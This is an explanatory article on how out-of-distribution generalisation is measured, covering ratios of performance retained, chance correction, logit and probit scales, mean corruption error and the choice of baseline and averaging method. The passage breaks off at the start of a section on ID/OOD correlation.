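# Metrics for out-of-distribution generalisation: performance retained, ID/OOD correlation and alignment, and the choice of baseline

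## What is measured when a model meets unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and output one label from a fixed list, such as "chair" or "teapot". A classifier usually does worse on pictures from a different camera, hospital or year than on pictures like those it was trained on. Researchers summarise this drop in performance as a single number in several ways, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about which model is better or whether a change in training helped.

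Formally, a distribution is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label. Nobody can write that rule down for photographs, so in practice the word means whatever a particular way of collecting and labelling pictures produces. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. OOD generalisation is a separate problem from OOD detection, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) describes as spotting inputs from unseen classes, on which a model should ideally abstain.

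ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classifiers, consists of photographs from Flickr and similar sites, where chairs, for example, mostly stand upright in the expected rooms. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes at random rotations, from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Leading classifiers of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet. MIT News, in *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*, gave the fall as 97% to between 50% and 55%. Some of the fall had little to do with odd angles. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) reports that models do 20–30% better on these photographs when they receive the isolated object instead of the whole cluttered scene.

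### Test sets, accuracy and chance

To measure ID performance, researchers hold back part of the data during training and run the finished model on it. The share of correct answers on this held-out test set is the model's accuracy, and the share of wrong answers is its error. (Some papers also give top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The 97% above is almost certainly a top-5 figure.)

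Researchers use a test set to estimate a model's accuracy over the whole distribution from which the set was sampled. Sampling error is a smaller worry than a change in the distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. They rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch, with the same photo source and labelling instructions, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. So a careful attempt to repeat the same procedure produced a different distribution, with slightly harder images.

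Raw accuracy also needs to be compared with chance accuracy, which is the accuracy of random guessing, or 1/k for k equally frequent classes. If one class dominates, always predicting that class does better than 1/k. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", chance is 50%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with 95% ID accuracy on this dataset ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital. The worst of these models were about as accurate as random guessing on the new slides. With a hundred equally frequent classes, 50% accuracy would be fifty times chance.

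### Two experiments that share a name

Papers use "OOD accuracy" for the results of two quite different experiments.

In the *frozen-classifier* experiment, researchers train a model, stop changing it, and run it on shifted images that carry the same labels. Miller and colleagues do this with thousands of models, evaluating each on one ID and one OOD test set. Because the labels have to match, Barbu and colleagues score ImageNet classifiers on only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that are also in ImageNet. The shift can be artificial, such as added fog, or natural. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with natural shifts, including wildlife photographs from new camera traps and tissue slides from new hospitals. On the slides, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%.

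The *probe* experiment requires new labels as well as new images, and understanding it takes some knowledge of how a network is built. A deep network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the pixels into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the previous list into a new one, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The list a layer outputs is called that layer's features, or representation, of the image. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on these features while the network stays frozen. For a feature list r, the probe computes W·r + b, which gives one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b.

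Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which take readings without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a probe for the ImageNet labels had an error of 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Each layer receives only the output of the layers before it, so the improvement comes from rearranging existing information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Low probe accuracy therefore shows that the classes are hard to separate linearly in those features, though the information may still be present.

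A network's last layer is of little use for a task with new labels, because it scores the old classes. Researchers usually remove it and train a probe on the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared the two layers in 16 networks and found the penultimate features better for nearly every network and dataset. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used penultimate features to classify food, flowers, aircraft, textures and other things in 12 new datasets. They called this transfer learning, a term much of the literature still uses.

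Other papers use the term OOD generalisation when they probe a network on classes it was not trained on. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. In most of their experiments, the penultimate layer was not the best one to probe, because the later layers compressed the features and lowered OOD accuracy. They call this the tunnel effect. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) also trains on CIFAR-10 and probes on CIFAR-100, which it calls an "out-of-distribution dataset".

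The largest study of this kind used here is *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024). Harun, Lee and colleagues trained 64 networks, put probes on every layer (8,604 probes in all), and tested each network on eight new datasets. They compared training factors, meaning anything that researchers vary in training to see its effect on OOD performance. These included the resolution of the training images, the number of classes, network depth, and augmentation, which here meant random crops and mirror images of the training pictures.

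Testing a probe measures something different from testing a frozen classifier. A probe on new labels is trained on labelled examples from the new dataset and tested on images from the same dataset, so the images are unfamiliar to the network's features but not to the classifier on top. A high score shows that the features are useful for a new task, but it is weak evidence of how the original classifier would perform on a shifted image, such as one of an overturned chair. A frozen classifier can also fail on shifted images even when its features would support an accurate one.

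Accuracy scores are also hard to compare directly when the datasets have different classes. One of Harun and colleagues' networks, a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels without augmentation, reached 48.69% on STL-10 and 4.47% on CUB-200. STL-10 has ten classes and CUB-200 has 200 species of bird, so the first score is about five times chance and the second about nine times. Subtracting either score from the network's ID accuracy would mostly measure the difference in difficulty between the two sets of classes. A probe on ten easy new classes can even score higher than the network does on its own training classes, which would make the "loss" negative.

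Some experiments fall in between. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, keep the labels and shift the images, as with a frozen classifier, but they replace the classifier with a probe on an earlier layer. They train the probe on ID data only ("zero-shot") or on some OOD examples ("few-shot"). *Stranger Things* (2026) trains probes with unchanged labels on the DINO family of image networks and tests them on objects without their usual neighbours. The gap between typical and atypical scenes grew from 19.3 for the first DINO to 21.5 for the second and 23.9 for the third. To interpret an OOD accuracy, it helps to know whether the labels changed and which data the final classifier learned from.

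### What a raw OOD score leaves open

Raw OOD accuracy is the most common metric, as *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) notes before adding a second one. It shows how good the model is on the new data. For somebody who has to pick a model for exactly those data, that may be all they need. Researchers who study robustness usually want to know something else:

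- How much does the model lose when the data change?
- Does it do better on the new data than models of its ID accuracy usually do?
- Do ID and OOD accuracy rise together?

The size of the loss depends on where the model started. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but it has lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, and Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

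A model's own ID and OOD scores are not enough to compare its robustness with that of other models. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, ResNet-152 scored 67.0% and the much older AlexNet 44.0%, a difference of 23 points. On the original test set they scored 78.3% and 56.5%, a difference of almost 22 points, so nearly all of ResNet-152's advantage on the new images was already present on the original ones. Taori and colleagues describe ID accuracy as a confounder for this reason. OOD accuracy rises and falls with ID accuracy, so an intervention can appear to improve robustness when it has only made the model a better classifier. Separating the two effects requires knowing what OOD accuracy is normal for a given ID accuracy, which has to be learned from a collection of ordinary models.

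To tell whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together, we need both scores from multiple models. Miller and colleagues found that, for many shifts, these pairs of scores lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

The same difficulty arises with training factors. With augmentation, the ResNet-18 above improved from an average of 16.87% to 34.85% over the eight new datasets. This made it much more useful, but the reason is unclear from the two averages alone. The network may have become better at classifying images in general, or its last layers may have discarded less of the information needed for the new tasks.

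Researchers therefore normalise the raw OOD score by dividing it by a reference, or comparing it with one, called the normalising baseline. This can be the model's own ID accuracy, the OOD accuracy of its best layer, or a trend fitted to other models. Each choice brings its own assumptions. Using an ID score, for instance, assumes that the two test sets are equally hard, which may not be true. Slides from a new hospital could be harder to classify even for a model trained in that hospital. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues guard against this by training a second model partly on the new distribution and running both models on the same test images. On satellite photographs, the second model reached 48.6% accuracy in its worst region and the ordinary one 32.3%. Because the test images were the same, differences in their difficulty cannot explain the 16-point gap.

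### Stretching the accuracy scale

Accuracy is also hard to compare across models because it is bounded at 0% and 100%. On the ordinary scale, a rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 98% to 99% are both one point, but the first removes one error in fifty and the second removes half the errors.

Two functions, the logit and the probit, spread out the accuracy scale. The logit of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). The probit of p is the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area to its left. Both functions equal 0 at 50% accuracy, and they approach minus infinity as accuracy nears 0% and plus infinity as it nears 100%.

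| Accuracy | Odds of a correct answer | Logit | Probit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 | −1.28 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 98% | 49 | 3.89 | 2.05 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The step from 98% to 99% accuracy is nearly eighteen times as long as the step from 50% to 51% on the logit scale, and about eleven times as long on the probit scale. Logits are easier to interpret because, as Kornblith and colleagues explain, adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, whatever the model's starting accuracy.

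The transforms are useful in practice because they let straight lines hold over a wide range. For CIFAR-10 models with original accuracies between 83% and 98%, Recht and colleagues fitted a line on the untransformed scale, in which new accuracy equals 1.69 times the original accuracy, minus 72.7 points. Extended downward, that line predicts an accuracy of zero for a model that scores 43% on the original test set, and negative accuracies below that, although a model that guesses at random would get about 10% on both test sets. A line fitted to logits or probits, converted back into percentages, curves near both ends and always stays between 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues report that their trends are substantially more precise on either transformed scale than on the raw one.

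Neither the logit nor the probit of accuracy corrects for chance. When classes are equally frequent, random guessing gives 0 on both scales with two classes, but a logit of −2.20 with ten and −4.60 with a hundred. A model with perfect accuracy has no finite logit or probit.

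## Percentage of performance retained, and what it is a percentage of

The simplest way to normalise an OOD score is to divide it by another score and multiply by 100. Researchers often call the result the percentage of performance retained. The name leaves out the denominator, which differs between papers.

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a network scores 80% on an ID test set with ten equally frequent classes, so chance is 10%. On shifted images of the same classes, a probe on its penultimate layer scores 48% and a probe on its best layer scores 60%. A second network, trained on images with the same shift, scores 72% on the shifted test images.

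| Reference | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own ID accuracy | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| The same, after subtracting chance | (48 − 10) / (80 − 10) | 54% |
| The network's best layer on the OOD data | 48 / 60 | 80% |
| A network trained on the OOD data | 48 / 72 | 67% |
| The gap between chance and that second network | (48 − 10) / (72 − 10) | 61% |

All five results describe the same 48%, so one paper could report "80% retained" and another "60% retained" for the same network.

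Some papers instead divide by the score of a fixed reference model. They usually compare error rates, so a lower percentage is better. If an older model gets 65% of the shifted images wrong and this network gets 52% wrong, the network makes 80% as many errors as the older model.

### The model's own ID score

Dividing the OOD score by the model's own ID score shows how much of its usual performance the model keeps when the data change. Michaelis and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors on artificially damaged images and called this ratio relative performance under corruption. Other papers report the drop rate, which is 100% minus the percentage retained, or 40% in the example. In work on artificial damage, the ID score is usually called the "clean" score because it comes from the undamaged versions of the same images. The two scores are easy to compare because the scenes and labels are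 identical.

The ratio can make a weak model look good, though. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from the readings of other sensors. It simulates ten kinds of sensor fault and divides a model's average error under faults by its error without them, so 1 means no loss and higher numbers are worse. (The error is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.) In estimating heart rate from a wristband, a network called ModernTCN is on average more accurate with a faulty sensor than one called PatchTSMixer is with working ones, yet ModernTCN has the worse ratio, 2.19 against 1.10. Its error rises from 2.41 to 5.27 beats per minute, while PatchTSMixer's rises from 9.32 to 10.25.

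Chance accuracy distorts the ratio too. The worst of Miller and colleagues' tissue-slide models fell from 95% to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, yet they retained 53% of their accuracy. Subtracting chance from both scores before dividing gives (50 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 0, which better describes what the models could still do. If chance is the same on both test sets and the model does worse on the OOD one, this correction always lowers the percentage. It matters most when there are few classes. With ImageNet's thousand classes, chance is 0.1% and the correction changes very little.

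So far both tests have posed the same task. When a probe learns new labels, it's hard to say what the ratio means at all. Suppose researchers probe the network from the example on a dataset with two new classes, and the features turn out to be useless, so that the probe guesses. It scores 50%, and 50 / 80 is 62.5% "retained", more than the 60% in the example. Subtracting each dataset's own chance accuracy repairs this particular case:

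corrected ratio = (OOD accuracy − OOD chance) / (ID accuracy − ID chance)

Correcting for chance doesn't solve the general problem, because chance accuracy reflects only part of a dataset's difficulty. Telling two species of sparrow apart is harder than telling ships from teapots, but chance accuracy is 50% for both tasks.

### The best layer of the same network

Harun and colleagues use new labels throughout, and they avoid this problem by taking both numbers from the same OOD dataset. They define the percentage of OOD performance retained as

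r = 100 × a_p / a_m

where a_p is the OOD accuracy of the probe on the penultimate layer and a_m is the OOD accuracy of the best probe at any layer. If the penultimate layer is the best one, r is 100%.

ID accuracy doesn't appear in this formula, although readers may assume from the name that it does. In the example, r is 80%, but the network's OOD accuracy is only 60% of its ID accuracy. The 80% means that probing the penultimate layer, which is the usual practice, gives four fifths of the OOD accuracy that probing an earlier layer would give.

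This is a sensible way to measure the tunnel effect, which is what Harun and colleagues designed it for. A dataset's difficulty and number of classes affect both a_p and a_m, so the researchers can average r over eight very different datasets. Of their 64 networks, 39 had an average r below 80%, which they call a strong tunnel, and only four had 95% or more. Augmentation raised the average r from 64.26% to 78.41%.

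r is an incomplete measure of OOD generalisation in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the ratio of the penultimate layer's accuracy to the best layer's, not on how high either is. A network whose probes score 30% at every layer has an r of 100%, while the network in the example, with 48%, has an r of 80%. Lowering only the best layer's accuracy raises r. If a training factor improves both layers in the same proportion, r doesn't change. Harun and colleagues think something like this obscured the effect of image resolution in their own results.

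Two smaller problems also distort r. Harun and colleagues don't subtract chance accuracy when calculating it, so on a ten-class dataset where the best layer reaches 60%, a penultimate layer with no useful information would still give an r of about 17%. Also, a_m is the highest of many measurements, each with some sampling error, so it tends to be slightly too high, which makes r slightly too low.

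### A model trained on the target data

The reference can also be a second model or probe trained on the OOD data. Researchers test both models on the same OOD test set and divide the original model's score by the reference's. The comparison by Koh and colleagues on satellite photographs works this way, and their scores give 32.3 / 48.6, or 66% retained.

A paper's wording doesn't always make clear which score the percentage is relative to. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trains probes on the internal features of language models to predict whether an answer is reliable. It keeps the test set fixed, varies the training data, and reports each OOD score as a percentage of the "ID" score. That ID score comes from a different probe, trained on data from the same dataset as the test questions, and not from the same probe's own ID performance, as the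 wording suggests. The percentage therefore compares two probes on the same questions, so it can't be an artefact of one test set being harder than another.

For short answers by the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on a mixture of other datasets retained 73%, while one trained on a single other dataset for the same task retained 41%. For long answers, the probe trained on a mixture retained only 9%. These figures depend on how answers are marked right or wrong. Marking them with a language model instead of an automatic score for factual consistency raised the 73% to 81% and the 9% to 42%.

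A method can retain a fairly high percentage of its performance and still not be worth using. The 73% is a score of 0.46 divided by one of 0.63. A much simpler method, which needs no training and uses the probability the language model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57 on the same questions.

A reference trained on the target data can also help to explain a failure. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) studied Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, by training probes to recover the position of the robot's gripper from the model's features. Probes trained on familiar scenes did well on those scenes but badly on scenes with changes such as different lighting or camera angles. New probes trained on the changed scenes recovered part of the loss. Of the three results, the original probe's on the changed scenes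 was the worst in 96.6% of the comparisons. Much of the information about the gripper was therefore still in the features, but in a form that the original probe couldn't use.

Ruiz and colleagues compare the three scores without dividing them. Their score is R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. It is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average position, and it has no lower limit. The transferred probes for the position of the object that the robot handles had a median R² of −1.32 on one set of features and −3.33 on another. Dividing a negative score by a positive reference would give a negative percentage, which can't be interpreted as the share of performance retained.

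The practical drawback of this reference is that it needs labelled data from the target distribution, often a lot of it. If there are few examples, the model trained on them will be poor, and the model being evaluated may "retain" more than 100% of its performance.

### Shares of a gap

The last row of the table uses both a floor and a ceiling:

share of the gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

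If the floor is chance and the ceiling is a target-trained model, this measure equals the target-trained ratio after chance correction. Some papers use other floors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trains strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. Its floor is the weak model's performance, and its ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) trains models on easy questions and tests them on hard ones. Its ceiling is a model trained on hard questions, and its floor is a model trained on neither.

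The 0.63 and 0.46 reported by Stacey and colleagues are themselves shares of a gap. They discard the answers that the probe rates as least reliable, a few at a time, and track the average quality of the remaining answers. A score of 0 matches random discarding, and a score of 1 matches discarding with perfect knowledge of the answers' quality. A negative score means that the probe did worse than random discarding. One design fell from 0.63 with matching training data to −0.36 when its training data came from a single dataset for a different task.

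Whether a share is good depends on the floor. In the example, 48% accuracy covers 61% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. If the floor is a simple existing method that already reaches 40%, the same 48% covers (48 − 40) / (72 − 40), or 25%. Both descriptions are fair, but the second is usually more interesting to someone who already has the simple method.

Gap shares become unstable when the floor and the ceiling are close together. One percentage point of accuracy changes the share by 1 / (ceiling − floor), which is 1.6 percentage points if the floor is 10% and the ceiling is 72%, but 50 if the floor is 70%. Recht and colleagues noted that a test set of 10,000 images leaves an uncertainty of up to about one point in any accuracy, so with a two-point gap, that uncertainty alone can shift the share by up to about 50 percentage points. The floor and the ceiling are also measured with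 error, and if the measured ceiling falls below the measured floor, the share changes sign.

A single dataset with a small gap between floor and ceiling can distort an average of shares. Suppose a method recovers about 60% of the gap on nine datasets with wide gaps, but scores one point below the floor on a tenth, where the gap is half a point. Its share on the tenth is −200%, which pulls the average over all ten down to about 34%. It's safer to average the scores, floors and ceilings over the datasets and compute the share from those averages, or at least to report all three next to the share.

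### A fixed reference model

All the ratios so far use a different denominator for each model, or at least for each task. The best-known metric for corrupted images instead uses the results of one older network as the denominator for every model.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They called the result ImageNet-C. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so before averaging they divided a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. For a corruption c, with E for the share of wrong answers at each strength,

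CE_c = (sum of the model's E over the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's E over the five strengths)

The average of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so by this weighting it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images, and mCE doesn't separate the two. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

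Relative CE_c = (sum of the model's E − clean error) / (sum of AlexNet's E − clean error)

where the subtraction applies at each of the five strengths. This compares how much the two models' errors *rise*. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy in general. Some later networks did improve on both. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%), but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

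Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's error is 56.5% on images with altered brightness and 92.3% on images with impulse noise, which is randomly scattered wrong-coloured pixels. One extra point of error on brightness therefore raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. The imbalance is larger in relative mCE, which subtracts AlexNet's error on clean images, 43.5%, from each denominator. This leaves denominators of about 13 and 49 points, so an extra point on brightness raises the score nearly four times as much.

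An mCE means little unless the reference model is named. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) gives two values for the same ImageNet model, which was trained on images with patches of added noise. The model scores 0.714 relative to AlexNet and 0.872 relative to a baseline trained with only flips and crops. Without the three noise corruptions, these scores become 0.736 and 0.969. The AlexNet-based values suggest a large improvement on all kinds of corruption, but the 0.969 shows that the method beats ordinary training by only 3% on corruptions other than noise.

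Differences in image preparation and terminology also make it harder to compare numbers between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, and reports the plain average error alongside mCE. In digital pathology, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022) uses "corruption error" for a plain average with no reference model, and "relative corruption error" for that average divided by the model's *own* clean error. A relative corruption error of 1 therefore means that corruption did not increase the model's error on average, whereas under Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition it means that corruption increased the error as much as it does for AlexNet.

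### Accuracy ratios and error ratios

Computer-vision papers sometimes divide accuracies and sometimes errors. The two ratios can rank models differently, as they do for AlexNet and ResNet-50, even though accuracy and error always add up to 100%.

AlexNet's 15 published errors average 78.9%. Multiplying each one by ResNet-50's corruption error for the same corruption, then averaging the results, gives an average error of about 61% for ResNet-50.

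| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on ImageNet-C | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C as a share of clean accuracy | 37% | 51% |
| Error on ImageNet-C as a multiple of clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Odds of a correct answer on ImageNet-C as a share of clean odds | 21% | 20% |

ResNet-50 looks more robust than AlexNet when measured by the share of accuracy it keeps, but less robust when measured by how much its errors multiply. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the same change is a larger proportion of a smaller starting value, and ResNet-50 has a small clean error while AlexNet has a low clean accuracy. For example, a model that falls from 99% clean accuracy to 97% keeps 98% of its accuracy, while its error rate triples.

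Whether to use the ratio of accuracies or of error rates depends partly on the consequences of errors. If a person has to fix every mistake, the ratio of error rates is the relevant one, because tripling the mistakes triples the work. General comparisons of robustness are more awkward, since the result depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones.

Odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, avoid this problem because swapping right and wrong only inverts the ratio and leaves the ranking unchanged. Both networks keep about a fifth of their odds, so their accuracies fall by nearly the same distance on the logit scale. This fits the conclusion Hendrycks and Dietterich drew from the relative mCE, although one pair of networks is not much evidence for preferring odds in general.

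### Averaging the ratios

Benchmarks usually cover several datasets or corruptions, so evaluators have to average the ratios. If they use the arithmetic mean, which model ranks higher can depend on which one is the reference. Suppose model A makes 10% errors in fog and 40% errors in noise, and model B makes 20% errors in both. With A as the reference, A scores 1 and B scores (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25, so A ranks higher, since lower is better. With B as the reference, B scores 1 and A scores (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, so B ranks higher.

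Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned about this in *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarising computer benchmarks. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by the geometric mean of the denominators. Changing the reference therefore divides every model's score by the same amount, so the order can't change. A and B tie, since the square root of 10 × 40 is 20.

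This problem occurs with real results. Brandt and colleagues tested three ways of making one of their networks more robust, and the order of two of them, PGD and F2F, depends on the reference. PGD trains the network on inputs altered to cause the largest possible mistakes, while F2F first trains it to reconstruct signals from faulty sensors. The table below averages the published errors under faults over nine datasets, using two references. The references are a naive predictor, which always gives the average value from the training data, and whichever model did best on each dataset.

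| Reference | Type of mean | PGD | F2F | Lower error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive predictor | Arithmetic | 0.537 | 0.581 | PGD |
| Best model on each dataset | Arithmetic | 1.545 | 1.508 | F2F |
| Naive predictor | Geometric | 0.509 | 0.469 | F2F |
| Best model on each dataset | Geometric | 1.430 | 1.318 | F2F |

The better method changes from one comparison to the other when results are averaged with the arithmetic mean, but F2F is about 8% ahead in both with the geometric mean, which Brandt and colleagues report.

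Mean corruption error is an arithmetic mean of ratios, so in principle it has the same weakness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write of the choice of AlexNet that "any baseline will do". That is true for putting the corruptions on a similar scale, but the choice could still affect how models rank. How often it does can be calculated from published tables.

The seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main table rank in the same order whether AlexNet or ResNet-50 is the reference. ResNet-50 would come first under any reference, because it has the lowest error on each of the 15 corruptions. Changing the reference can reverse the order of two models only if each has lower error than the other on some corruptions, and a reversal is likely only if their totals are close.

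*PixMix* (2021) reports results for two networks whose ranking depends on the choice of reference. One was trained with AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each picture, and the other on stylised images, whose textures come from other pictures. With AlexNet as the reference, the stylised network has an mCE of 70.9 and the AugMix network 71.0. The stylised network is better on the three kinds of noise and on pixelated images, and the AugMix network is better on fog, low or high contrast, and zoom blur. If either network is the reference, it scores 100 and ranks first, because AugMix scores 100.3 relative to the stylised network and the stylised network scores 100.4 relative to AugMix. These differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the table's entries are rounded to whole numbers, so the two networks are best described as tied.

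On this evidence, the choice of reference matters little for mCE. It can decide a near-tie, so a lead of half a point is not good evidence that one model is better, but it hasn't produced a large reversal in either table. This is probably partly because AlexNet's errors on the 15 corruptions differ by a factor of only about 1.6. In the sensor benchmark, by contrast, the best model's error relative to the naive predictor ranges from 0.11 on one dataset to 0.77 on another, so switching between those two references changes the weights by a factor of nearly seven.

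The geometric mean treats halving the error on one dataset as exactly cancelling a doubling on another, even if the first change is from 2% to 1% and the second from 40% to 80%. It also fails if any score is zero or negative. If all the errors are in the same units, a plain average of the raw errors is an alternative. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that mCE equals this average when the reference has 100% error on everything.

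### What recent benchmarks divide by

Benchmarks for models that predict numbers rather than classes also have to choose a baseline, but they can't use chance accuracy. Three benchmarks from 2026 use the model's own clean error as the baseline for a headline measure of robustness, and all three supplement that measure.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) divide the error under a sensor fault by the clean error. They aim to remove ID accuracy as a confounder, citing Taori and colleagues' argument. They compute the ratio for eight kinds of simulated fault, such as a stuck sensor or missing data, and keep the worst of the eight.

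Their results also show that the ratio does not measure absolute accuracy. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training, has the second-lowest degradation of seven forecasters on both the air-quality and wind-turbine data, but its clean error on those datasets is no better than that of a forecaster that repeats the last value it received. On road-traffic data, adversarial training (again with PGD) lowers the absolute error but worsens the ratio. A predictor that ignored its sensors entirely would have a perfect ratio of 1, because nothing that happened to the sensors could affect it.

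A small clean error causes the opposite problem. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, test 26 models that count people in photographs, and report the rise in average error as a percentage of the clean error. One model, Gramformer, miscounts by an average of 60.3 people on the crowded scenes of the ShanghaiTech A dataset, and by 74.7 when the images are damaged, a rise of 24%. On the sparser scenes of ShanghaiTech B, its error rises from 7.2 to 17.4 people, or 142%, even though the increase is smaller in people (10.2 compared with 14.4). Hasan and Peng warn that their percentage is sensitive to the denominator on ShanghaiTech B for this reason.

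One alternative baseline is a naive predictor, which serves numerical prediction much as chance serves classification. Brandt and colleagues divide the model's error by the error of always predicting the training average. A result of 1 means the model is on average no better than that constant prediction, whatever its clean error was. They prefer this to a reference like AlexNet because the denominator is the same for every kind of fault, so harder faults still get worse scores. Dividing by AlexNet's error on each corruption makes a corruption that is hard for every model look no worse than an easy one.

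They also give the formula that connects their two ratios:

error under faults / clean error = (error under faults / naive error) × (naive error / clean error)

The last factor is how many times better the model is than the naive predictor on clean data. For heart rate it is about 9.5 for ModernTCN and 2.4 for PatchTSMixer, so ModernTCN's performance can fall much further before it matches the naive predictor's. On simulated data from a chemical plant, even the best model's error is 77% of the naive predictor's. Most of the models lose around 1% or less under faults, but this is weak evidence of robustness because none of them was much better than the naive predictor to begin with.

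Hasan and Peng take the other option and adapt mCE, replacing AlexNet with an established counting network called CSRNet. Median rise in error and mCE rank the models quite differently. CCST has the lowest median rise, 12.2%, and an mCE of 0.798. STEERER-HRNet has the best mCE of all 26 models, 0.722, despite a median rise of 22.3%. The worst mCE, 1.623, belongs to a very small network called MCNN, whose median rise of 23.6% is about average. MCNN counts badly on clean images and worse on damaged ones, and only mCE reflects this, because it compares each model's errors with those of another model.

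All three benchmarks also publish the unnormalised errors on clean and damaged inputs, so readers who prefer another denominator can compute the ratio themselves.

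## Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy

The percentages above describe one model at a time. A correlation takes a set of paired ID and OOD accuracies and measures how closely the two rise and fall together. The usual choice is the Pearson correlation coefficient. For n pairs, where x_i is an ID accuracy, y_i is the matching OOD accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

ρ = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

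A pair adds to the numerator if both accuracies are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

What ρ measures about generalisation depends on what each point represents. Most papers plot one point per trained model, but Harun and colleagues plot one per layer of a single network.

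### Across the layers of one network

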